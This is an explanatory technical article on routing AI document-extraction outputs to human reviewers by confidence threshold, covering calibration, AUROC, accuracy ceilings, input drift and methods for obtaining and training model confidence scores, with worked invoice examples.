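# Routing AI outputs to human reviewers by confidence threshold when inputs drift

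## How confidence-based routing works and what changes when inputs drift

In confidence-based routing, software extracts information from a document, such as an invoice, receipt or form, and attaches a confidence score to each output. Outputs whose score reaches a chosen threshold go straight into the accounting system or database, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Machine-learning researchers call the general idea selective prediction. In industry, handling the accepted outputs without review is called straight-through processing.

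The arrangement saves money because nobody reviews the accepted outputs, but that is also its weakness. People set the threshold using a batch of past documents, for which outputs with a score of 0.9 were correct at a certain rate. Drift is a change in the incoming documents relative to those used to develop the score and set the threshold, such as when a supplier redesigns its invoice or a branch office starts sending phone photographs instead of scans. After drift, outputs with a score of 0.9 may be correct at a different rate, while the threshold stays the same.

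### One invoice, field by field

A scanned invoice enters the pipeline as a page image. Some pipelines first run optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the image into text with positions on the page, and pass that text to a language model. Others give the image directly to a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images. Either way, the model fills in fields the business chose in advance, such as the invoice number, the date and the total.

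A scoring step then gives each field a number, usually between 0 and 1, which can come from the model itself or a separate classifier. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) computes one score for each invoice field from 40 signals, including the probabilities the model gave to the text it wrote and the sharpness of the scan. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) adds a second score for the place on the page that supports the value, so a reviewer can see where to look.

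In the last step, the system compares each field's confidence score with the threshold. If it accepts nine fields on an invoice and doubts one, the reviewer has only that one to check. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, describes the aim as a contract to accept as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted fields below a target.

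Here is an invented invoice with ten fields, seven of them correct.

| Field | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 0.99 | yes |
| Invoice date | 0.97 | yes |
| Currency | 0.95 | yes |
| Total due | 0.93 | yes |
| Supplier name | 0.91 | no |
| VAT amount | 0.85 | yes |
| Net amount | 0.80 | yes |
| Purchase order number | 0.75 | no |
| Payment terms | 0.60 | yes |
| Delivery address | 0.40 | no |

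Base accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct before any routing, is 70%. With a threshold of 0.80, the pipeline accepts seven of the ten fields, so coverage, the share of outputs it accepts, is also 70%. One of the seven, the supplier name, is wrong, so the accepted error rate, which the research literature calls selective risk, is 14%. The reviewer gets the other three fields, corrects two and confirms the payment terms.

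A stricter threshold does not always help. At 0.90 the pipeline accepts only five fields, but the wrong supplier name is still among them, so the accepted error rate rises to 20%. At 0.92 it accepts four fields, all correct. Plotting the accepted error rate against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. For this invoice, the error rate is 0% at 40% coverage, then 20%, 17%, 14%, 25% and 22% as the pipeline accepts each additional field, and 30% at full coverage. The curve is jagged because there are only ten fields. With thousands, it usually climbs fairly steadily as coverage grows, and a business picks its operating point on it.

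The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per field or per document. If the pipeline accepts all ten fields of an invoice and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, nearly 10% of such invoices will contain at least one error. In practice, one bad scan can spoil several fields at once, so the errors occur in fewer invoices than that. A supplier's claim of "99% accuracy" means little unless the supplier specifies whether it refers to fields or documents.

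### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two properties of a confidence score that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely scores match observed accuracy. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of outputs scored 0.9 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones, whatever its scale.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the outputs into bands of similar score, finds the gap between the average score and the share correct in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by band size. On the invoice above, the five fields with scores over 0.9 average 0.95, but only 80% are correct, a gap of 0.15. The three fields between 0.7 and 0.9 average 0.80, and 67% are correct, a gap of 0.13. The remaining two average 0.50, and one is correct, so they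 have no gap. The weighted average gives an ECE of 0.115. The scores are too high overall, which is called overconfidence.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Seven correct fields and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. All seven correct fields outscore the delivery address, six outscore the purchase order number, and four outscore the supplier name. The correct field therefore scores higher in 17 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

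If every score in the table is replaced with 0.70, the average score equals the accuracy, so the ECE is zero and the calibration is perfect. But the score is useless for routing, because a pipeline must accept or reject tied scores together. Any threshold up to 0.70 accepts all ten fields, including the three errors, and any higher threshold accepts none. The AUROC, which counts a tie as half a win, is 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use the same constant score of 0.7 as an example and point out that predicting the overall accuracy every time can push ECE toward zero.

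Something close to this happens with real documents. In one configuration of VERDICT, the score for values that Google's Gemini 3 Flash extracted from shareholding notices had an ECE of 0.044, which looks very good, but an AUROC of 0.510. About 77% of the values were correct, and the score was almost no help in finding the other 23%.

The opposite case is a perfect ranking on the wrong scale. Suppose each of the seven correct fields scores 0.30 and each of the three wrong ones scores 0.10. These scores are far off as probabilities. The ECE is 0.46 with the same three bands as before and 0.52 with bands a tenth wide (its dependence on where one draws the bands is a known defect). Yet a threshold of 0.20 accepts the seven correct fields and sends the three wrong ones to the reviewer, so the AUROC is 1.

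Kumar's invoice score is a milder case of the same thing. The model, GPT-4o, had a base accuracy of about 73%, and the score had an AUROC of 0.928 and an ECE of 0.199. Kumar then rescaled the scores with isotonic regression, which maps old scores to new ones using a step function that never decreases. This lowered the ECE to 0.034 and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.926.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibration that preserves this order leaves it unchanged. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that such rescaling also preserves the set of outputs accepted at a given coverage, and therefore the accuracy of that set. Recalibration may change the threshold needed to accept the top 80% of fields, but not which fields those are. Making the accepted set more accurate requires adding information to the score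 that reorders the outputs.

Calibration is still useful because it lets a business read a threshold as a probability and compare scores from different sources, which becomes important once the documents are a mixture. But a low ECE alone is not evidence that routing will work, and even ECE and AUROC together can be misleading. Harikrishnan and colleagues describe a "base-rate trap" in which a score for evidence locations had an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006. Only about 2% of the locations were correct, so nearly all of them scored low and the pipeline could accept just 1% of fields. Reporting coverage and accepted error rate together at one threshold would have exposed this problem.

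### The ceiling on accepted accuracy

However good the score, it cannot create correct outputs. This puts a hard limit on routing, and the derivation takes three lines. Suppose a pipeline produces N outputs, of which a fraction *a* are correct, and accepts a fraction *c*. The accepted pile holds *c*N outputs. At most *a*N of them can be correct, since no more correct outputs exist. So

accepted accuracy ≤ *a* / *c*,

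with a maximum of 100% once coverage is at or below base accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot call this the perfect-ordering upper bound, because only a score that ranks every correct output above every wrong one attains it.

If 73.3% of fields are correct and the system accepts 80% of all fields, at most 73.3 / 80, or about 92%, of the accepted fields can be correct. More generally, if *a* is the share of all fields that are correct and *e* is the target error rate, coverage (the share of fields accepted) cannot exceed *a* / (1 − *e*). With 73.3% of fields correct, a 1% error target limits coverage to 74%. On the 800 receipts that Gurram ran through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, where 49% of fields were correct, a 10% error target limits coverage to about 54%. Raising that limit without allowing more errors requires a more accurate extractor.

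The ceiling can also be used to check published claims quickly. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage on a test set of 267 fields, of which about 196 are correct. But 80% of 267 is roughly 214 fields, and 99.1% of those is 212, more than all the correct fields in the set, so the figure cannot be right as stated. In the abstract, Kumar instead reports 99.1% as the accuracy in the "top confidence band", which is possible if that band holds less than about 74% of the fields.

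Real scores fall below the ceiling by amounts that vary along the curve. For example, *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, GLiDE V1.2, that picks one answer from a list. Its tasks are general decisions rather than document fields, but the table of thresholds has the same form. The model had a base accuracy of 81.5% and an ECE of 2.0%. The last column below is derived from the ceiling.

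| Threshold | Coverage | Accepted error rate | Lowest possible error at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 13.8% | 10.2% |
| 0.6 | 82.9% | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 8.0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 2.6% | 0% |

The shortfall is widest where coverage is close to base accuracy. At that coverage, a perfect ranking would have removed nearly every error, but the actual ranking left 10.5%. The bottom row also shows that a threshold of 0.9 on a well-calibrated score gives an error rate below 10%, though it is commonly misread as giving exactly 10%. An output that only just passes has an expected error of 10%, but most accepted outputs score higher, and the accepted error rate is the average over all of them.

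### Where the idea comes from

Selective prediction began with character recognition. C. K. Chow published a paper on optimum character recognition in 1957, followed by *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gives the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. The rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold, and it assumes that the true probabilities are known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification", defined coverage and risk in the form still in use, and asked which combinations of the two a learner can achieve. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to deep networks. The user sets a target error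 rate, and a search over labelled examples finds the threshold. On ImageNet, they could hold the error at 2% while accepting almost 60% of images, counting an error when the right label was not among the network's five best guesses. The result holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

Drift breaks that condition. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied the problem directly in an early paper, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a BERT model, small by today's standards, on one set of reading-comprehension questions and tested it on an even mix of that set and an unfamiliar one. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. With the raw probability as the confidence score, the system could answer 48% of questions at 80% accuracy. A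 small classifier, trained to predict errors with the help of examples from a third dataset, raised that to 56%. Because the model answered only about 60% of the mix correctly overall, even a perfect confidence score would have reached only 75%.

These figures are dated, but the mechanism behind them still applies. Kamath and colleagues found that their classifier ranked answers only slightly better than the raw probability did when the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar. The raw probability did worse when the two groups were mixed, because an answer that had a 45% chance of being right on an unfamiliar question got the same score as one that had an 80% chance on a familiar question. A single threshold cannot separate the two. Calibration does affect ranking in this case, because scores that are too high for only some inputs put the answers in the wrong order.

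### Three kinds of drift

A new supplier's invoices might put the total in a box at the top left and the due date in the footer. The pages look different, but the question "what is the total due?" has the same kind of right answer as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A fixed threshold can then fail in two ways. If the scores drop along with accuracy, fewer fields pass and reviewers have more work, but the error rate among accepted fields stays the same. If accuracy drops but the scores do not, wrong fields pass and the review queue looks normal. Most real cases are a mix of the two. In the 2020 question-answering study, the probabilities fell on unfamiliar questions, but not enough to match the drop in accuracy.

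Lower base accuracy also lowers the ceiling on accepted accuracy. If base accuracy falls from 73% to 60% while the pipeline still accepts 80% of fields, the ceiling falls from about 91% to 75%. Selecting fields by confidence score may then leave accepted accuracy further below the ceiling than before. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs and on tissue slides from a different hospital, and found that the gap to the ceiling grew as the shift became stronger.

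Inputs can drift through a change in the mix of familiar document types. For example, a company that has always received some handwritten delivery notes among its printed invoices may receive three times as many in the harvest season. The model's accuracy and confidence scores stay the same for each type, so the threshold still sends the same share of each type to reviewers. But the overall figures change, including the error rate among accepted outputs that someone measured once and wrote into a contract.

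In the last kind of drift, the documents stay the same but the definition of a correct value changes. Suppose the finance department decides that "total" now means the amount before tax. The pipeline still extracts the same value from the same page with the same score, but that value is now wrong. Coverage does not change. If the pipeline accepts each of ten fields equally often with a 1% error rate, and the total is now wrong on every invoice, the error rate among accepted values rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. No statistic computed from the page images or the scores can reveal this, because neither has changed, so someone has to compare accepted outputs with the new definition.

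The term "label shift" has no settled meaning. *To Adapt or to Annotate* (2022), a study of question answering, uses it for cases where the inputs stay the same but the right answer for a given input changes. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) use it for inputs whose true label is not among those the model can assign. For example, a sorter that can only label documents as invoices or receipts will mislabel every customs declaration, and any that clear the confidence threshold will be accepted with the wrong label. Readers should check which meaning applies when the term appears in a vendor's documentation.

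### A mixture worked through

The effect of changing proportions is simple to calculate and easy to underestimate. Suppose that at a fixed threshold 1% of accepted fields are wrong on familiar layouts and 10% on new ones. Write *s* for the share of incoming fields that come from new layouts, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the coverage on familiar and new layouts. Then

accepted error rate = [(1 − *s*) *c*₁ × 1% + *s* *c*₂ × 10%] / [(1 − *s*) *c*₁ + *s* *c*₂].

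If the pipeline accepts both kinds equally often, *c*₁ and *c*₂ cancel, and the accepted error rate is a weighted average of the two error rates. When 2% of fields come from new layouts, it is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10%, or 1.18%. When 20% do, it is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10%, or 2.8%. New layouts' share of the accepted errors rises from about a sixth to over two thirds.

The model, the score, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of layout were the same for both figures. Coverage was also the same, so the reviewers' queue stayed at its usual length.

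Equal acceptance is the unfavourable assumption. If the confidence score falls on unfamiliar layouts, the pipeline will accept fewer of their fields. Suppose it accepts 80% of familiar fields and 40% of new ones, with the same error rates as before. As the new share grows from 2% to 20%, the accepted error rate rises from 1.09% to 2.0%, which is a smaller rise than under equal acceptance. Coverage falls from 79% to 72%, so the share of fields going to reviewers rises from about 21% to 28%. The business pays for a third more review, but the increase is also a warning sign that the incoming mail has changed.

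## Confidence scores taken from the model itself

The model that reads a document can also produce the confidence score used to decide whether a person checks its output. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of getting such a score and sorts them into three families: those that use the probabilities the model assigns to its text, those that compare several answers to the same question, and those that prompt the model to rate its own confidence.

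The table lists four widely used scores. Its token figures come from *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), which compares the number of tokens Alibaba's Qwen3-32B read and wrote for each method with the number it needed to give only an answer. A token is the unit of text a language model handles, such as a short word or a few digits.

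| Score | What the pipeline does | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Log-probabilities | 1.0× |
| P(True) | Shows the model its answer and reads the probability of "True" | Log-probabilities, or repeated samples | At least one more call |
| Verbalized confidence | Asks the model to write a number | Text only | 1.7× |
| Self-consistency | Collects several answers and takes the share that agree | Text only | 4.0× for four samples |

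The texts in that study were short, such as film reviews and product listings. With an invoice, the page accounts for most of the tokens, so asking for a confidence score in the same call should increase the total by a smaller percentage. Each extra sample may still require the model to process the page again.

### Token probability

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. Some interfaces return the probability of each token the model chose, usually as a logarithm (the log-probability, or logprob). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that these probabilities are the only confidence signal a model produces as part of generating text, whereas a prompt has to ask for verbalized confidence.

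Most document fields span several tokens, so the pipeline has to combine their probabilities into one score. For example, a model might write an invoice total as four tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.99, and a delivery address as twenty tokens with a probability of 0.97 each.

| Way of combining | Total | Address |
|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Product of all tokens | 0.58 | 0.54 |
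| Length-normalised (geometric mean) | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The first token's probability is enough when the answer is a one-word label, but here it misses the doubtful part of the total. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the exact string. It falls with every extra token, so the address scores below the total even though each token in the address had a high probability. Length normalisation removes that penalty by averaging the log-probabilities and converting the mean back into a probability. However, averaging also dilutes the effect of the one doubtful token in the total, which would then pass a threshold of 0.85. The minimum token probability catches that token, but a longer field is more likely to contain a meaningless low value.

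All four measure how plausible the string is given the text before it, which can differ from whether it is correct. If a model divides probability between "3 March 2026" and "03/03/2026", both correct, whichever it writes gets a lower score. If the OCR has misread a digit, the model may copy the wrong digit with near certainty because, as Kumar notes, it cannot observe the OCR failure.

Reasoning before answering can also make a model's token probability less useful as a confidence score. In tests by Merdjanovska's team, the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's token probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to guessing, when the model reasoned first. This is probably because the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the probabilities of the final tokens reflect little of the earlier uncertainty.

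The method also can't be used when an interface doesn't return log-probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the interfaces that don't. This varies by model, since Kumar's invoice score used log-probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) avoids the problem of alternative wordings by having the model choose between fixed options. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees the original question and its own full response, then judges whether the answer is true or false, with "True" as option A. The researchers request the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and convert the one for "A" to a probability, which they use as the score.

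Without log-probabilities, one can ask the same question several times and count how often the model replies "True". *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and got an ECE of 0.164 on trivia questions and 0.312 on science questions. Counting how often ten sampled answers agreed did better, at 0.140 and 0.256. GPT-3.5 is old, but P(True) has a weakness with newer models too, because the model is checking its own answer. If it misread a 7 as a 1 the first time, it may do so again when it checks.

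### Verbalized confidence

The usual method is to prompt the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100, either with the answer or in a second turn, which works through any interface. One variation asks for several candidate answers with a probability for each and keeps the most likely one. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for four guesses instead of one, its expected calibration error (ECE) on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065, meaning its scores matched its actual accuracy more closely. The scores were only slightly better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with the area under the accuracy-coverage curve rising from 0.744 to 0.763.

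*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports experiments that altered a model's internal activity to trace where its stated confidence comes from. The model forms a confidence estimate while it answers, stores it just after the answer, and retrieves it when it writes the number. The stored estimate explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so the number does not simply restate those probabilities.

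Other experiments suggest that the estimate depends only weakly on the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) inserted answers into the prompt and had open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters write only the probability. On average, the models gave a correct answer 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong answer more in 22%. The form of the answer had a larger effect than its correctness. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 0.114.

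Models that read page images have the same problem. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found notable miscalibration across vision-language models, though less in those that reason with images. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B describe an image, reason and answer, and then replaced one of those parts with an alternative. Replacing the description left the model's confidence nearly unchanged in about 40% of cases, and in 82% to 90% of cases for a version trained for better calibration.

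The image stayed available to the model throughout, so ignoring a poor description of it is partly defensible. The results of a second test are harder to defend. Yang and colleagues hid progressively more of the model's written reasoning from it, and its confidence dipped a little, then rose again once all of the reasoning was hidden. A larger calibrated version had a low ECE of 0.081 but was more confident on average without its reasoning than with it. Like a constant score, such confidence can achieve a low ECE just by matching the usual accuracy, which is the first thing to become outdated when the type of document changes.

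### Self-consistency

To measure self-consistency, the pipeline runs the same prompt several times with some randomness in token choice and calculates the share of runs that give the most common answer. If four of five runs return a total of 1,284.50, the score is 0.8. Before comparing document fields, the pipeline should convert dates and amounts to a standard format so that differences in punctuation don't count as disagreement.

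Self-consistency detects errors that vary from run to run. Suppose an invoice shows one total before a discount and another after it, and the model always takes the upper one. Five runs agree, and the wrong amount scores 1.0. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors. It reports that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models get larger, while self-consistent ones stay as frequent or become more so. If that pattern holds, self-consistency loses value as extractors improve, because it cannot detect a growing share of the remaining errors. All four types of detection method in the study performed poorly on self-consistent errors. A detector that added evidence from a second model's internal activity did better, since different models tend to repeat different errors, but it requires access to that model's internals.

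### Few distinct values, few thresholds

When confidence scores take only a few values, a business has only a few places to set the threshold. On SST-2, a set of 872 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B's stated confidence took only eight different values, and it was exactly 95% for more than half of the answers.

Suppose the business wants the accepted labels to be 98% accurate. One threshold rejects 23.6% of outputs and gives 97.9% accuracy, and the next rejects 39.7% and gives 98.7%. Because the confidence scores are clustered, there is no threshold between the two, so meeting the target means rejecting another 16% of all outputs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores clustered in the same way, with or without reasoning, and a scale from 0 to 9 made the clustering worse.

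Merdjanovska and her co-authors recover a finer score from the same text. When a model writes "95", it has assigned probabilities to the other digits too, and their method takes the expected value over all of them:

confidence = Σ 10*d* · P(tens digit = *d*) + Σ *d* · P(units digit = *d*), with *d* running from 0 to 9.

Suppose the model writes "95" for two fields. In the first, the tens digit had probabilities of 0.7 for 9, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 6, which contribute 63 + 16 + 6 = 85. The units digit had probabilities of 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0, which add 4, for a score of 89. In the second field, both digits had probabilities close to 1, so the score stays near 95. The plain method gives both fields the same score. The formula treats the two digits as independent, although the model's choice of the second depends on the first. It uses this approximation because interfaces return probabilities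 only for the text the model wrote.

With digit weighting, rejecting 28.1% of Qwen3-32B's outputs on SST-2 was enough to reach 98% accuracy on the rest, compared with 39.7% without it. Over four datasets, the AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and the ECE hardly changed, so most of the benefit is in the choice of thresholds. Digit weighting takes no more computation than asking for the number, but it requires log-probabilities and a model that writes each digit as a separate token.

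### How a curve between two points reverses a ranking

Sparse scores also distort comparisons between methods. Methods are often compared by AUARC, the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of accepted outputs against the share rejected. A score with few distinct values gives only a few points on that curve, so the analyst has to choose how to interpolate between them.

In an invented example, four samples agree completely on 70% of outputs, and 80% of those outputs are right. The strictest threshold rejects the other 30%. The only stricter option is to reject everything, where the curve is set to 100% accuracy by convention. Drawing a straight line between these two points gives the method an average accuracy of 90% between them, where no thresholds exist. Stepwise interpolation keeps the curve at 80% until the next real threshold, which is also the accuracy a business would get, on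 average, if it rejected some of the tied outputs at random.

Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated both versions for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification datasets:

| Method | AUARC, straight line | Rank | AUARC, stepwise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, four samples | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Verbalized, two guesses | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
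| Verbalized, mean of four samples | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

Self-consistency falls from first place to last. Token probability keeps the same area because it produces enough distinct values to fill the curve. The digit-weighted score, at 0.736 stepwise, matches the best method in the table at about a quarter of the cost. Researchers often use a general-purpose scikit-learn function that draws the straight line, so a reader who sees self-consistency ranked first in a published comparison should check how the area was computed.

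### The same answer under a different prompt

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on all the text before it, including the instructions. Kim and Kang measured the size of this effect using answers from five open models on each of four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer, its verbalized confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability.

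Token probability averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of answers also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Verbalized confidence, which was held fixed, had an AUROC of 0.702, so it was better than token probability with the bare question but worse with the original prompt, even though the answers were the same. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the better score switched by more than statistical noise could explain.

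Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Adding a request for a short answer, with no mention of confidence, brought the two scores nearly level. The effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was much weaker when the models chose from listed options, and in that setting the same score always gave the better ranking. The shift is therefore less of a concern for pipelines that sort documents into fixed categories than for those that copy out free text.

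Kim and Kang recommend measuring token probability under the prompt that produced the answer and setting the threshold from those scores. Editing the extraction prompt can therefore make an old threshold wrong even if the documents haven't changed. The threshold also doesn't carry over if the model starts checking another system's answers. When scored under the same prompt, answers that came from a different prompt averaged 0.187 lower than answers the model had produced under that prompt.

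### Stated confidence in commercial models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested how well 15 commercial models state their confidence, using 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They scored the models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875.

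Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the fifteen did worse than the guesser, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Nearly all its stated confidence values were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident on questions about spatial reasoning and about exact words in well-known books. It was one of Google's newest models in the test, so a routine upgrade to a newer, cheaper model can make the confidence score worse.

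The benchmark's finding that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated is less well supported, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (82.7%), has the same Brier score as Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. The wide spread among the other models is stronger evidence that calibration needs to be tested separately from accuracy. None of the benchmark's questions involved reading a document.

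### Training a model to state better confidence

Tian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method that rewards responses people prefer, generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's log-probabilities. Several newer methods include confidence in the reward. One of them, RLCR, gives each answer a reward of *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is 0.99 for a right answer stated with 0.9 confidence, −0.81 for a wrong answer at 0.9, and −0.04 for a wrong answer at 0.2.

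In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain why this reward has less effect than expected. A model learns only from the confidence values it states. The three models they examined stated a value below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, so training could rarely reward a low one. In their test with Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise.

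The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. For each mathematics question, the researchers collect 50 responses and give each a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the correctness of the response (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, the correct responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then draw equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that training covers the whole scale. The model is trained on only the confidence score of wrong responses, not on their reasoning.

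The models trained on mathematics. The unfamiliar data were eight sets of general questions.

| Qwen3-8B after | Familiar: AUROC | Familiar: Brier | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: AUROC | Unfamiliar: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.719 | 0.332 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.452 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.173 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.292 |
| RLCR only | 0.824 | 0.144 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.311 |
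| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.128 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.232 |

On unfamiliar questions, the combined training nearly halves the Brier score, but from a very poor starting point. Stating 45.7% confidence every time, the share of answers that were right, would score 0.248 (0.457 × 0.543). The trained model scores 0.232, only slightly better than that constant forecast. On familiar mathematics, it scores 0.128 against 0.220 for the same kind of constant. RLCR alone does worse than the constant on unfamiliar questions. The comparison does favour the constant forecast, because calculating the average requires labelled answers from the new data.

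A calibration figure can be misleading under drift. On the unfamiliar questions, CalibSFT alone cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.657 to 0.612. All five reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried improved on both measures on unfamiliar data when they started from CalibSFT.

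When the goal is routing, training can directly reward a model for ranking its answers well by confidence. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RLSR, which sorts a batch of answers by stated confidence and gives higher-ranked answers larger weights. In a batch of four, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. The model gains an answer's weight as reward if the answer is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong, so the penalty for a mistake is about eight times as large at the top of the ranking as at the bottom. The paper's actual batches held 1,536 answers.

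Training Qwen2.5-7B on one question-answering set raised the accuracy of its most confident 10% of answers from 46% to 66% on the same kind of question, but only from 59.1% to 62.0% on six unfamiliar datasets. The other two training methods in the comparison, RLCR and one that rewards only correct answers, lowered the accuracy of the most confident 10% on the unfamiliar datasets to between 52% and 54%.

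Luo and colleagues also simulated a deployment on medical exam questions. They chose a threshold on 1,272 questions to reach 75% accuracy on accepted answers, then applied it to 1,273 others. Accuracy for the model trained with RLCR was 81.0% on the first set and 72.2% on the second, below the target. For the RLSR model it was 78.9% on both. The second-set figures rest on very few answers, because only 1.4% of the RLCR model's answers and 3.0% of the RLSR model's were accepted, about 18 and 38 questions. One more correct answer would have put the RLCR model above the target. Both sets also came from the same exams, so the test measures how well a threshold carries over to new questions of the same kind, which is much easier than handling drift.

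### Reading and steering the model's internal signals

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that a model already holds information about its own accuracy but fails to report it. They recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of three open model families and looked for a direction in them that predicts how often the model gets a question right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the position along one direction correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. They then found the direction that predicts the model's stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04.

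The prompt also affects this relation. When the model only rated its confidence, without solving the problem, the two directions were partly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same call, the directions opposed each other, with a similarity as low as −0.63. This is a reason to test asking for the confidence in a separate call, although the evidence comes from small models answering exam-style questions.

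Their correction reads the accuracy signal and adjusts the model's activations until the stated confidence matches it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The adjustment also works on unfamiliar data, though its range depends on the model. A direction derived from mathematics problems could move Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on general-knowledge questions anywhere from 4% to 76%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 58% to 69%. A pipeline also needs the accuracy signal to remain reliable on the new documents, because that signal sets the target for the adjustment. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial interfaces don't provide.

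Another approach is to train the model to state in one run the confidence that repeated samples would reveal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% to 95%. The plan kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was correct. It failed because this filter removed nearly every low-confidence example, so the model learned to say 95%. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

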